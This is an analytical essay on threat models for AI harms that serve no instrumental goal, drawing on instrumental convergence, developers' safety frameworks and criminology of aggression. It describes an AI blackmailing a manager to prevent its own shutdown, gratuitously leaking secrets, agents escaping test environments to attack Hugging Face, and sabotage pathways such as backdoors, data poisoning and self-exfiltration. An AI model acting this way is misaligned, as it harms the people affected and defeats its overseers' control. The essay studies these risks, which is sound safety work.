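# Threat models for AI harms that serve no instrumental goal

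## What a threat model is, and why most treat harm as a means

A threat model describes what could cause harm, how, under what conditions, and how severe the harm could be. Security engineers write them for banks and computer networks, and AI developers now write them for their own systems. Most threat models for advanced AI treat harm as a means, where the system hurts people because doing so helps it reach some other goal. Harm that serves no other goal gets much less attention.

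An AI system with access to a company's email might find one message in which a manager plans to shut it down on Friday and another that reveals the manager's secret affair. The AI threatens to expose the affair unless the manager cancels the shutdown by Thursday. AI developers have staged tests much like this. In a second scenario, nobody plans to shut the AI down and the manager has no power over it, but it publishes the secret anyway. The AI gains no time, money or influence by doing so, and it doesn't advance its assigned work. The manager may be worse off than in the first scenario, since a blackmailer has a reason to keep quiet while the victim complies. The leak is *harm without a payoff*, meaning harm that brings the AI nothing it could use toward any other goal.

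### What goes into a threat model

A threat model for the blackmail needs a source, a route, conditions, a severity and safeguards. The source is what causes the behaviour, here a goal that the AI cannot reach once it is off. The route is the series of steps in which the AI reads the mailbox, learns the secret and writes the threatening letter. The conditions are that the AI knows about the shutdown and that the threat has some chance of stopping it. Severity covers the damage to the manager and, more seriously, the operators' loss of the power to switch off their own system. As safeguards, the company could deny the AI access to the mailbox or make sure that no single manager can call off a shutdown.

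The leak follows nearly the same route as the blackmail, but its source is unclear, it requires little more than opportunity, and one of the safeguards stops working. Changing who can cancel a shutdown removes the incentive for blackmail, but it doesn't prevent a leak that had no such incentive.

Developers base much of their safety work on threat models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's strategy and describes the sequence for misuse, where a person uses an AI to cause harm. Threat modellers ask what the AI can do, what a hostile person could do with it, and what kinds of people might try. They then describe the most plausible pathways to harm and the expected damage. The developer uses these descriptions to decide which capabilities to measure, builds test tasks, and sets a score above which safeguards must be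 in place. A red team (people paid to attack the safeguards) then looks for weaknesses, and the results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. Company safety policies show a similar pattern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one in which each catastrophic outcome has a threat scenario that lists the steps leading to it.

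If a threat model omits a pathway to harm, nobody designs a test for that pathway or sets a threshold for it.

Shah and colleagues sort risks into four areas. *Misuse* is harm that a user intends. *Misalignment* is harm that the AI causes knowingly, against the developer's intent. *Mistakes* are harms that the AI did not foresee, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. *Structural risks* arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. The blackmail and the leak both count as misalignment, because the definition covers harm the AI causes knowingly, whatever its reason.

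Shah and colleagues grouped risks into four areas by which ones respond to similar safeguards, and they say the areas are neither exclusive nor exhaustive. By that standard, harm without a payoff needs its own area only if it calls for different safeguards, as the leak seems to. Their strategy also covers only harm serious enough to damage humanity significantly, and it defers the more speculative risks. One leaked affair is far less serious than that. A sceptic can fairly grant that such leaks will happen and still want to see how they could grow into something large.

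### Goals, means and convergence

The usual explanation of why an AI would knowingly do harm distinguishes two kinds of goal. An agent pursues a *terminal goal* for its own sake (Bostrom calls these "final" goals) and an *instrumental goal* because it helps to reach another goal. Agents with different terminal goals can share an instrumental one, just as drivers with different destinations nearly all stop for fuel at some point. Survival is both kinds of goal for most people, who value it for itself and also need it for everything else they want to do. In this literature, a system has a goal if it picks the actions most likely to bring about some outcome, which doesn't imply that it has feelings or is conscious.

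*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different terminal goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as resources and survival. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early statement of it in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007; in print 2008), where he argued against the idea that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In a March 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he used the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess while it is switched off, so it will act to prevent that. It will also try to get more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal. Omohundro said it would behave like a human sociopath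 obsessed with chess, with no built-in concern for whom it hurts in getting them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and its standard form. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, paired it with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any terminal goal. Orthogonality by itself would make an unfamiliar AI unpredictable. Convergence puts some predictability back: certain things raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed five:

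- staying in existence
- keeping one's present terminal goals unchanged
- improving one's own reasoning
- better technology
- more resources

He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file their tax return, though few feel an urge to do it.

Bostrom's own example shows how harm comes out of a harmless goal. Suppose an AI's sole terminal goal is to calculate decimals of pi.

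1. The AI will produce more decimals in the future if it still exists and still has that goal. It therefore has a reason to prevent both its shutdown and any change to its goal.
2. Calculation takes computers, and computers take matter and energy. It therefore has a reason to acquire more of both, with no obvious point at which to stop.
3. People could switch it off or rewrite it, which makes them a potential threat. They also consist of matter and live on energy, which makes them a resource.
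4. While people are strong enough to resist, cooperation probably yields more decimals than conflict does, and the AI behaves well. If it comes to expect more decimals from a world without people, its behaviour changes at once.

The last step is a comparison of expected values. Write $N$ for the number of decimals the AI will ever calculate, $H$ for a plan that harms people and $C$ for a plan that cooperates with them. The AI chooses $H$ only if

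$$E[N \mid H] > E[N \mid C].$$

Human suffering appears on neither side, so it neither deters the AI nor attracts it. If harming someone doesn't change $N$, the AI has no reason to do it, and if the harm takes any effort, the AI has a reason not to. An agent of this kind would blackmail the manager but would never leak the secret if it gained nothing by doing so.

The chain has many versions. An article in Scientific American uses a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot disables its off switch because it cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom drew a much larger conclusion, that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligent machine. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, disputes how far convergence supports that conclusion.

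In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) break the standard case into four questions. The first is why an AI would seek power, and the answer is that power is useful for most goals. The second is why it would succeed. It might be far more capable than people, there might be a great many copies of it, or people might hand power over. The third is why that would end in disaster. The AI would compete with people for resources and influence, and might disempower them to stop them interfering. The fourth is why anyone would deploy such an AI. One reason is competition between companies and governments, and another is that the AI might look safe until it is deployed. Harm to people enters at the third question, as a consequence of competition over things that both sides can use.

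Some evidence supports this way of thinking. In August 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated an incident in which OpenAI had given AI agents test tasks that were accidentally impossible to solve honestly. Hundreds of the agents broke out of their test environment and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said the agents had worked hard to get better internet access because it might be generally useful, not because a particular cheat required it. This is quite close to what Omohundro had predicted for chess robots.

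### Indifference, not malice

Writers in this tradition have argued for almost two decades, in nearly the same words, that an AI would harm people out of indifference rather than malice. The best-known version, which Gallow quotes, is from a 2008 book chapter by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you" but can use your atoms for something else. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues put "Indifference, Not Malice" in a section heading and dismissed AIs with "primate-like resentment for their low tribal status" as science fiction. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says "The issue is not malice, but indifference." A footnote there adds that a superintelligence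 would have no "literary taste for slow deaths" and would prefer whichever plan is fast and reliable.

An indifferent AI can harm people as a means to its goal, as the blackmailer does, or as a side effect of pursuing that goal, as when it takes the energy they need to survive. Either way, the act as a whole serves the AI's goal.

The slogan combines two claims that need different support. The first is that an AI can be dangerous without being malicious, and the pi example makes a decent case for it. The second is that we should not expect an AI to be malicious. The pi example has no bearing on this claim, because it assumes an AI with no interest in people. The support comes instead from a warning against anthropomorphism. Bostrom borrows Yudkowsky's illustration of old pulp magazine covers, which showed alien monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a giant insect would share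 the artist's taste. Expecting an AI to bear a grudge would be the same mistake. Bostrom argues that an artificial mind could have even less in common with people than an alien does, since evolution did not shape it, and that it would be easier to build one that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values.

That warning is reasonable for a mind whose design owes nothing to people. But in the same paper, Bostrom allowed that a digital mind built directly from a human template might inherit the template's motives. He had in mind a detailed computer copy of a human brain. Today's language models are not brain copies, but developers do build them from an enormous amount of human writing, which nobody was planning for in 2012. But Yudkowsky and Soares knew about language models when they wrote, and they still expect a superintelligence to have a huge number of strange preferences, none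 of which would be best satisfied by happy, living people.

Omohundro's lecture describes another exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict might rewrite its own goals so that it values retribution against anyone who harms it, even when that leaves it worse off, and then let its rivals see the change. This makes its threat to retaliate credible, because the agent would carry it out. The agent adopts the new goal as a means of deterrence, but once it has the goal, it would retaliate even when retaliation no longer gains it anything.

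### How a language model gets its behaviour

If a current AI system had a motive to hurt people for no further purpose, the most likely source would be its training. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human text, one fragment at a time. To predict well, it has to learn how people write when they are explaining something and when they are jealous, vengeful or cruel, because the text includes all of these. The resulting model can continue almost any document in almost any voice, but it has no settled character.

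*Post-training* turns this into an assistant with a set character. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score (the reward), and the training process adjusts it to score higher next time. Nobody specifies how the model should do the task, so it can pick up unintended habits. Bales and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which an AI learned to gather apples and avoid monsters in a simulated world, where collecting shields helped against the monsters. When the researchers moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields, which now wasted effort. This habit was harmless, but the experiment is relevant to the leak because a hurtful habit that raised the model's score during training could likewise show up later in situations where it has no benefit.

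*Fine-tuning* is further training of a model on a smaller, usually narrow dataset, such as a few thousand customer-service replies. It is cheap compared with the earlier stages of training, and a developer's customers and outside researchers often do it. It can also change the model's behavior on subjects outside the dataset.

A *persona* is a character, with typical traits and reactions, that a language model can enact. Post-training makes the helpful assistant the default persona, but the model learned to write many others in pretraining, and a prompt or a round of fine-tuning can lead it to enact one of them. Personas can therefore explain an AI's behavior in a way that has no counterpart in the pi example. A model enacting a vindictive character might leak the manager's secret because such a character would do that next, without calculating any advantage.

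The old reason for setting malice aside was that an artificial mind would have nothing human in it. That can no longer be taken for granted, although none of this shows that language models are spiteful or that a spiteful one could do much damage. It remains an open question whether a threat model that treats harm as a means misses anything important.

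## Does the standard argument leave out harm with no payoff?

Instrumental convergence is a thesis about means. It has no implications for what an AI wants for its own sake, so it neither predicts malice nor rules it out. Orthogonality leaves room for malice, since it allows a highly intelligent AI to have the goal of making people suffer. One can therefore accept the whole standard argument and still expect some harm that serves no instrumental goal.

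If there is a gap, it appears when somebody turns the thesis into a threat model. They can easily misread "an AI would harm people as a means" as "an AI would harm people only as a means", and then list no pathways for any other kind of harm. The published frameworks of the large AI developers give some idea of whether the developers make this mistake.

### What developers' frameworks cover

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels at which a model could pose a serious risk without extra safeguards. A model reaches the level for misalignment when its "instrumental reasoning abilities" give it enough situational awareness and stealth that the company can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". Situational awareness here means the model can find and use facts about its own deployment, and stealth means it can get around basic oversight. Google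 DeepMind (2025) added the risk of a system "deliberately undermining human control" in February 2025, to a framework that had mostly covered misuse.

So this category does presuppose strategic reasoning, but that ability can serve any motive. A model trying to undermine human control out of hatred would need the same planning skills as one doing so to get more computers, and it would reach the same level. The level misses harm that takes no planning and leaves human control intact. For example, an AI needs no stealth to publish a manager's secret. Google treats the risk from a model that reaches none of its levels as acceptable, reasoning that the model lacks the capabilities for serious harm. The company does consider a model's propensities once the model has reached the misalignment level, and it continues to review whether to add other kinds of risk.

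Anthropic defines its category by what the AI does. In the misalignment threat model of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an AI with powerful access inside an organisation uses it to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, in a way that raises the risk of serious harm later. The AI's reason for doing so doesn't matter, and a spiteful saboteur would count. The company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". It lists eight pathways:

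- holding back effort on safety research
- actively undermining particular safety research
- planting backdoors in code to help future misaligned models
- poisoning the training data of future models
- escaping and running outside the company's control
- running undetected inside the company
- undermining research at other AI developers
- undermining decisions in major governments

Only an AI with a plan would have reason to take most of these pathways, and cruelty to an ordinary customer is not among them. The company rates the risk from misalignment that arises on its own and takes some other pathway as low. Its main argument is that it looked hard for other pathways.

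Anthropic does refer to motives when it argues that its models are safe. One heading in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 reads "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". A model that occasionally lashed out without a plan would have no coherent goal and would presumably fall under the second half of that heading. Anthropic again found no dangerous coherent goals in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, but it did find a willingness to misbehave "in service of completing difficult tasks". Sceptics can fairly cite this finding, since the misbehaviour was a means to an end.

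OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also uses capability thresholds. The company's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and "loss of control". Loss of control is an outcome that an AI could bring about for any reason. But a pointless act of cruelty does not clearly fit any of these areas if the operators could still switch the system off.

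None of the three companies restricts its misalignment category to harm done as a means to a goal. They mostly leave out motives and look for strategy or a loss of control, so they miss harm that involves neither. That might be a sensible place to draw the line for a developer concerned with catastrophe.

### The case for leaving it out

Most possible goals have nothing to do with hurting people, so an AI whose goals came out more or less at random would almost certainly not be malicious. This conclusion depends on what "at random" means.

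Gallow makes the random draw precise. $D(W)$ is how much an AI wants the world to go in a particular way, $W$. Gallow draws these numbers independently, with the same average for every $W$ and equal chances of landing a given distance above or below it. An AI drawn this way is as likely to prefer act $A$ to act $B$ as the other way round. Gallow doesn't discuss malice, but the result applies to it. If $A$ is hurting someone and $B$ is leaving her alone, the AI is as likely as not to prefer hurting her. In a choice between three acts, it has at least a 25% chance of choosing any given one, including the most cruel. An AI with random desires therefore differs from Bostrom's calculator of pi, which has no preferences about people.

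What the random draw does make rare is a consistent attitude. Take $n$ separate pairs of possible worlds, where the two worlds in each pair differ only in whether someone suffers. The chance that the AI prefers the suffering in every pair is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n,$$

which for twenty pairs is about one in a million. Steady malice really is a tiny target. But steady kindness is just as tiny, by the same calculation, and developers still expect to get somewhere near it, because they aim for it. Once somebody is aiming, the size of a target tells us little about the chance of hitting it. We would need to know how the aim goes wrong.

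The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar point about counting. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those values were swapped, he would rob her. There are many more ways to wrong her than to help her, so most rearrangements of his values would favour some crime. That doesn't make him likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't shuffle his values at random. Thorstad uses the example against people who count possible reward functions to show that AIs will resist shutdown, but it works just as well against anyone who counts possible goals to show that AIs won't be cruel.

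A second argument is that instrumental harm is already enough for catastrophe. If an indifferent AI would kill everyone for their atoms, a threat model gains nothing by adding an AI that would do it out of hatred. This is reasonable, but it only helps people who already think the indifferent route is very likely, and it only concerns the worst outcome. A threat model for an office assistant has to cover smaller harms. The argument also assumes that safeguards against one route work against the other, but in the case of the leaked affair, one of them doesn't.

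The best argument for leaving malice out is that a malicious AI would seek power anyway. Bostrom's reasoning about an AI that wants to calculate as many decimals of pi as possible also applies to one that wants to cause as much suffering as possible, because it can cause more suffering if it stays switched on and has more resources. A developer who watches for power-seeking would catch this AI without considering its motive.

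The standard argument mostly works for a patient planner. It fails for a model that plays a vindictive character for one conversation, because that model isn't planning anything. It also fails when an AI already has all the power it needs to do harm, as an assistant with access to a mailbox does. Even a patient planner, if malicious, would differ in one way from an AI whose goal is to calculate pi, because it would choose to be cruel whenever cruelty took little effort and was unlikely to be caught.

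### Motives inherited from people

Developers start from human writing rather than from the space of all possible goals. People sometimes hurt each other when they have nothing to gain from it.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects both the view that training AI models to follow instructions guarantees they won't become dangerous and the view that training will inevitably make them seek power. The second view, he says, assumes that a model pursues a single narrow goal and works out everything else as a means to it. Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and personas in pretraining, and that post-training seems to select among these more than it gives the model a new goal. If that's right, a model is less likely to become obsessed with the decimals of pi than if its goals were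 drawn at random, and more likely to hold a grudge.

Amodei then argues that models develop many strange behaviours that nobody intended. He says some of these will be coherent and persistent, increasingly so as models learn to carry out longer tasks, and some of those will be destructive, at first to individuals and later perhaps to humanity. He concludes that we can take the risk seriously without a specific story about how it would happen.

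He does offer some possible stories. A model might decide to exterminate humanity because people eat animals. It might conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players. Or it might develop a personality that we would call psychotic, paranoid, violent or unstable in a person. "None of these are power-seeking, exactly," he writes. That is true, but only the violent or unstable personality is clearly a case of harm without a payoff. The first AI kills people to protect animals and the second kills them to win the game, so both harm people as a means to a goal.

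Amodei also suggests that power-seeking could be a matter of personality. Some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than any goal a mastermind might have, and a model might pick up the same taste from fiction. This complicates the argument that watching for power-seeking is enough. A developer who caught such a model hoarding computers would have found a real problem, but might then waste a lot of time looking for a plan that doesn't exist.

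Amodei claims only that the risk is real. His evidence comes mostly from experiments, including one in which Claude cheated during training after being told not to and then became destructive in other ways. This makes it plausible that training can shift a model's whole character, but it doesn't show that a violent character would survive post-training and testing and end up in a released product.

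Sceptics can draw some support from a later passage in the same essay, about people who might use AI to build biological weapons. Amodei notes that those with the skill to release a plague rarely want to, because killing huge numbers of people for no personal benefit takes "pure malice, intense grievance, or instability", which few people have. If models inherit human motives, these motives may be rare in models too. But the comparison is loose, because models learn from what people write, which differs from how people usually behave, and because a developer can run millions of copies of one model, all with the same flaw.

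Eight months earlier, the commentary site AI Frontiers published a milder version of the inheritance argument in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), which Peter Salib co-wrote. The article traces the classic case for AI risk to the premise that an AI's goals are drawn at random. But language models learn by imitating people, so their goals should roughly resemble people's, and in conversation they seem to.

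The AI Frontiers essay adds two caveats. First, newer models are also trained with rewards for correct answers to hard problems, however they reach them. This is closer to how developers built superhuman chess programs, whose play can look quite alien, and it could pull models back towards strange goals. Second, humanlike AI would still be dangerous, because humans are. But the danger the essay describes is competition for scarce resources, in which harm is again a means to an end, so its argument leaves out cruelty even without the assumption that AI goals are drawn at random.

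AI Frontiers also took the behaviour of language models in 2025 as evidence against instrumental convergence. That looks premature after the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents sought better internet access because it might be useful. A system can have humanlike motives and still seek things that are useful for many different goals.

### If convergence is weaker than it looks

Two philosophers dispute instrumental convergence itself, for quite different reasons. Gallow grants that an AI's desires are drawn at random. His first objection is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most of us get what we want, but few of us try to become one, because the effort and the risk of failure aren't worth it. Once effort and risk are counted, random desires favour only choices that leave less to chance, preserve the AI's present desires,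 or allow more choices later.

The last of these can lead an AI to risk its own survival, even though it sounds like self-preservation. Suppose an AI can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Far more plans begin with playing than with stopping, so an AI with random desires will probably play. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains "grains of truth" but is "mostly false", and that it at best weakly supports the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

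Thorstad doesn't grant the random draw. He separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would probably pursue those things.
3. They would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The standard case for catastrophe needs the third claim, but most arguments support only the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. For the third claim to hold, an AI would have to care far too little about whether it disempowers humanity, or care about something else so much that it outweighed every other concern.

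Alexander Turner and colleagues added a mathematical argument for convergence in 2021. They proved that, in a certain class of simple models, most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so most assignments favour avoiding it. Thorstad replies with a variation he calls Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with a huge closed network of harmless states where the AI does nothing but count sheep. By the same theorem, most reward assignments now favour going to Dreamland and staying there. If AIs would do that, giving them a Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger. If they would instead treat Dreamland as hardly different from being off, then counting states is not a good guide to what they would do.

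Thorstad's more optimistic points are less convincing. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for the right reasons. But a chatbot's answer to a question is weak evidence of what an agent does in the middle of a task. Thorstad himself distinguished moral understanding from moral motivation in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). That distinction matters even more for malice, since a cruel agent needs to understand very well what hurts.

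These criticisms make harm without a payoff more important in relative terms, and it's easy to mistake that for evidence that it is likely. Let $p$ be the probability that the instrumental route leads to catastrophe and $q$ the probability that harm without a payoff does. If the two are independent, the total risk is

$$p + q - pq.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $q$ is 1%. If $p$ is 50%, the total is 50.5%, and leaving out the second route hardly matters. If Gallow and Thorstad persuade us to lower $p$ to 2% but $q$ stays at 1%, the total falls to about 3%, and the second route accounts for a third of it.

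Some of the criticisms should also lower $q$. For malice to end in catastrophe, an AI would have to want harm on an enormous scale and want it more than anything else. That claim is as strong as the one about power that Thorstad finds unsupported. Developers also train against cruelty, probably harder than they train against ambition. Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on what desires, if any, future AI systems are likely to have, and estimating $q$ depends on the same work.

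## Sorting harmful acts by motive, with help from criminology

Estimating how often AI systems do harm without a payoff requires a way to tell those acts from other harmful ones. Psychologists and criminologists have faced the same problem with people since the early 1960s, and their continuing disagreements show where a classification of machine behaviour is likely to go wrong.

### Harm for gain and harm from anger

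Arnold Buss in 1961 and Seymour Feshbach in 1964 were among the first psychologists to distinguish aggression that is a means to another goal from aggression that aims to make the victim suffer. A robber who hits a shopkeeper to get at the till commits *instrumental aggression*, while hitting a neighbour out of fury is what psychologists usually call *hostile aggression* and criminologists call *expressive aggression*.

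As *Human Aggression* (Anderson and Bushman, 2002) describes it, the traditional definition of hostile aggression combines several claims: the act is impulsive and unplanned, it springs from anger, it responds to a provocation, and its ultimate motive is to harm the target. Instrumental aggression is supposed to be premeditated, unprovoked and aimed at something other than harm. This view draws on a theory from the 1930s that frustration makes people want to hurt someone. Later versions extended the theory to pain, stress and other bad experiences. People who have too much to lose by attacking whoever caused the bad feeling may attack an innocent third party instead.

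Researchers have used the distinction to classify killings. *Expressiveness and Instrumentality of Crime Scene Behavior in Spanish Homicides* sorts 448 homicides from 2010 to 2012 by how the offender behaved at the scene. It puts 387 in an "expressive-impulsive" group, 42 in two smaller expressive groups, and only 19, about 4%, in an instrumental group. *A Link between Psychopathy Affect and Instrumentality in Homicide* (2022) uses a different sample and allows a mixed class. It classifies 130 homicides as instrumental (about 29%), 103 as mixed and 219 as reactive. Because the samples and rules differ so much, we can't infer from either figure what share of all killers act for gain. But in both studies many killings don't fit the model of harm as a means, so criminologists needed a separate category for them.

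The 2022 study also found that killers who scored higher for callousness and lack of remorse on a standard psychopathy checklist were more likely to have committed instrumental homicide. This is only a correlation, but it fits the usual picture of an indifferent AI.

### Motive, trigger and planning

*Hostile* and *instrumental* describe the purpose of an act. Writers often use two other pairs of terms in their place, although these describe different things. *Reactive* and *proactive* describe what prompted the act, a provocation or the prospect of a reward. *Impulsive* and *premeditated* describe how much planning went into it.

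The pairs often coincide. A drunk who punches a stranger over an insult is hostile, reactive and impulsive. But someone who spends three months planning to poison a colleague over an insult is hostile, reactive and premeditated. A thief who sees an open handbag and shoves its owner aside to take it is instrumental and impulsive.

Babcock, Tharp and colleagues (2014), in *Similarities and Differences in Impulsive/Premeditated and Reactive/Proactive Bimodal Classifications of Aggression*, reviewed research on the trigger and planning pairs. They found a good deal of overlap; for example, proactive and premeditated aggression had similar links to psychopathy. Findings on other matters, such as delinquency and substance abuse, were mixed, and they concluded that the two pairs are distinct both in concept and in the data.

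A further objection, from a researcher named Howard, is that "reactive" and "proactive" already mix up motive with self-control. A common questionnaire measures proactive aggression partly by asking people how often they have "hurt others to win a game". A yes reveals that the person wanted to win, but not whether he planned to hurt anyone. Howard therefore treated motive and self-control as separate dimensions, which gives four types:

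| | On impulse | Under control |
|---|---|---|
| Response to something unpleasant | Rage | Revenge |
| Pursuit of something attractive | Recreation (hurting people for fun) | Reward (such as power) |

Graf, Yanagida and colleagues (2020), in *A tool for investigating the differential functions of aggressive behavior*, asked 587 Austrian students about all four types. The answers clustered into these types, although the researchers first had to drop some unclear questions about rage. Students' self-reports are weak evidence about why people hurt each other. Still, revenge and recreation are the interesting cases here, because neither fits well in a scheme with only hot-blooded reactions and cold-blooded pursuit of rewards.

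Evidence from prisoners also suggests that whether violence is planned does not reliably indicate its motive. Tapscott's *Towards an Improved Understanding of the Heterogeneity of Violence* studied 151 male inmates. Reactive violence was associated with anger, hostile thoughts and alcohol problems, while instrumental violence was associated with childhood maltreatment and an expectation of benefiting from crime. Impulsiveness did not predict either type of violence.

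This matters for AI because an agent's planning is often easier to see than its motive. If an agent writes out a ten-step plan and then leaks a manager's secret, we know that it planned the leak but don't yet know why.

### Is all violence instrumental?

Bushman and Anderson (2001), in *Is It Time to Pull the Plug on Hostile versus Instrumental Aggression Dichotomy?*, recommended giving the distinction "a dignified death". They argued that it gets mixed up with the difference between automatic and deliberate thinking, as it plainly does in the traditional definition, and that it ignores acts with more than one motive. A gang member who beats up a rival may do it to enjoy the rival's pain, win respect from his friends and scare off future attackers.

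A year later, *Human Aggression*, by the same two psychologists, proposed a fix. Every aggressive act has harm as its *proximate* goal, which is what the attacker is immediately trying to do, but acts differ in their *ultimate* goals. A robbery usually serves profit and an assault usually serves harm, but one act can serve several ultimate goals, so it doesn't have to be sorted into one of two categories.

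The sociologist Richard Felson went further in *Violence, Crime, and Violent Crime* (2009), which holds that all aggression is instrumental, including aggression in anger. In his view, people hurt others to get something they want when they find the likely consequences tolerable. They may want obedience, which can get them money or sex, or they may want retribution, status or excitement. People in a rage still make choices, though often bad ones.

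Most of Felson's evidence is against the idea that bad feelings automatically produce aggression. In laboratory studies, people who suffer something unpleasant don't become aggressive unless they blame someone for it. Illness and bereavement are extremely unpleasant, but they don't usually make people violent. Felson thinks a bad mood can make an attack more likely, but only because it interferes with careful decisions.

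If Felson is right, an AI that wants people to suffer gets a payoff whenever it hurts someone. Under the definition used here, though, harm is instrumental only if it brings the AI something it could use toward another goal. Obedience and status meet that test. Retribution for its own sake does not, because the avenger gains only the victim's suffering, but punishing someone to deter future offenders is instrumental. Excitement is harder to classify because a thrill is a kind of gain, but it can't be used for anything else. For a machine, we can leave excitement out unless someone shows that it corresponds to something.

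Even Felson, the strongest critic of expressive aggression, relies on a similar distinction, based on whether the offender wanted the harm, accepted it or didn't intend it. In what he calls predatory crime, such as most robbery, the offender is indifferent to the victim's suffering and would take the money without causing it if he could. In crimes that grow out of disputes, the offender values the harm, either because he thinks the victim deserves it or because it makes him look like the winner. A third group, which includes criminal negligence, involves no intended harm.

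I would drop the two categories and keep the questions about each act that hold up under the criticism: what it was for, what set it off, how far the attacker planned it, and whether causing suffering was part of the aim. The answers will often be uncertain. *The Homicide Offender Motive Scale (HOMS)*, a recent attempt at a better system for the courts, begins by acknowledging that criminal law has no agreed way to classify motives for homicide and that certainty about them may never be possible.

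### What carries over to machines

Criminologists have mostly treated AI as a tool, either for studying crime or for committing it. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, argues that they should also study AI agents as actors, especially agents that interact with each other. He sorts their conduct into three overlapping categories. *Deviant* behaviour departs from what designers or users expect, *unlawful* behaviour breaks a legal rule of any kind, and *criminal* behaviour breaks criminal law. These categories do not sort acts by motive. If an AI blackmails a manager to prevent a shutdown, it acts for gain, and the blackmail would be a crime in most places. Leaking the manager's affair for no reason might only breach a privacy rule.

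Campedelli then asks whether machines will simply mimic people. If they do, what we know about human behaviour is a useful guide to theirs, even if nobody can see their motives or be sure they have any. He doubts that this will last. Developers are running short of new human writing and train more and more on text that models produce. He argues that without enough human text, a model's behaviour will drift away from ours over successive rounds of training. A scheme for sorting human motives would then fit the models less and less well.

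He also asks whether theories of human crime will be enough, using the examples of two theories in which people learn crime from those around them. Machines might copy each other much faster than people do. They may also lack guilt and empathy, which would change how they learn from the consequences of their actions. I think missing emotions could both raise and lower the risk of harm, because people often attack out of anger and stop out of guilt.

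In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) applied 11 families of criminological theory to 18 incidents from 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face. They proposed that theories about opportunities and controls may transfer to AI more readily than theories that depend on human emotion or social attachment. For example, an analyst can establish that someone left a password exposed without knowing the motives of the agent that used it.

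One example is routine activity theory, in which a crime needs a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of anyone able to prevent it. The theory assumes a supply of offenders and deliberately leaves out their motives. Lemieux and Abouzeid found that its structure fitted the incidents with little change.

Their results for *strain theory* are more revealing because the theory has two versions. In Robert Merton's version, from 1938, a society prizes a goal but blocks the legitimate ways of reaching it, so some people use illegitimate ones. An AI agent that uses a stolen password when it can't finish its task by permitted means looks similar. Lemieux and Abouzeid rated this fit as "partial". The sequence of events matched, but nobody had compared blocked tasks with feasible ones under the same safeguards, so they couldn't say that the blockage caused the rule-breaking. In one set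 of tests, some agents broke the rules even when their instructions left a legitimate route open.

In Robert Agnew's 1992 version, bad experiences make people angry or miserable, and those feelings lead to crime. Lemieux and Abouzeid concluded that this version does not transfer to AI because it depends on negative emotion, which "cannot be asserted here".

Merton's version describes harm for gain, and Agnew's is much closer to expressive aggression. Lemieux and Abouzeid had decided in advance not to attribute mental states to the systems, so any theory that relies on feelings was bound to fail, and the result is not evidence that machines do harm only for gain. None of the eight types of deviance in their typology is harm for its own sake, which slightly favours the sceptics. This support is weak because the study did not code motive, and because its sample consists of incidents that someone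 noticed and disclosed, mostly involving agents working on an assigned task. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe the exercise as a check on plausibility, not a test of the theories.

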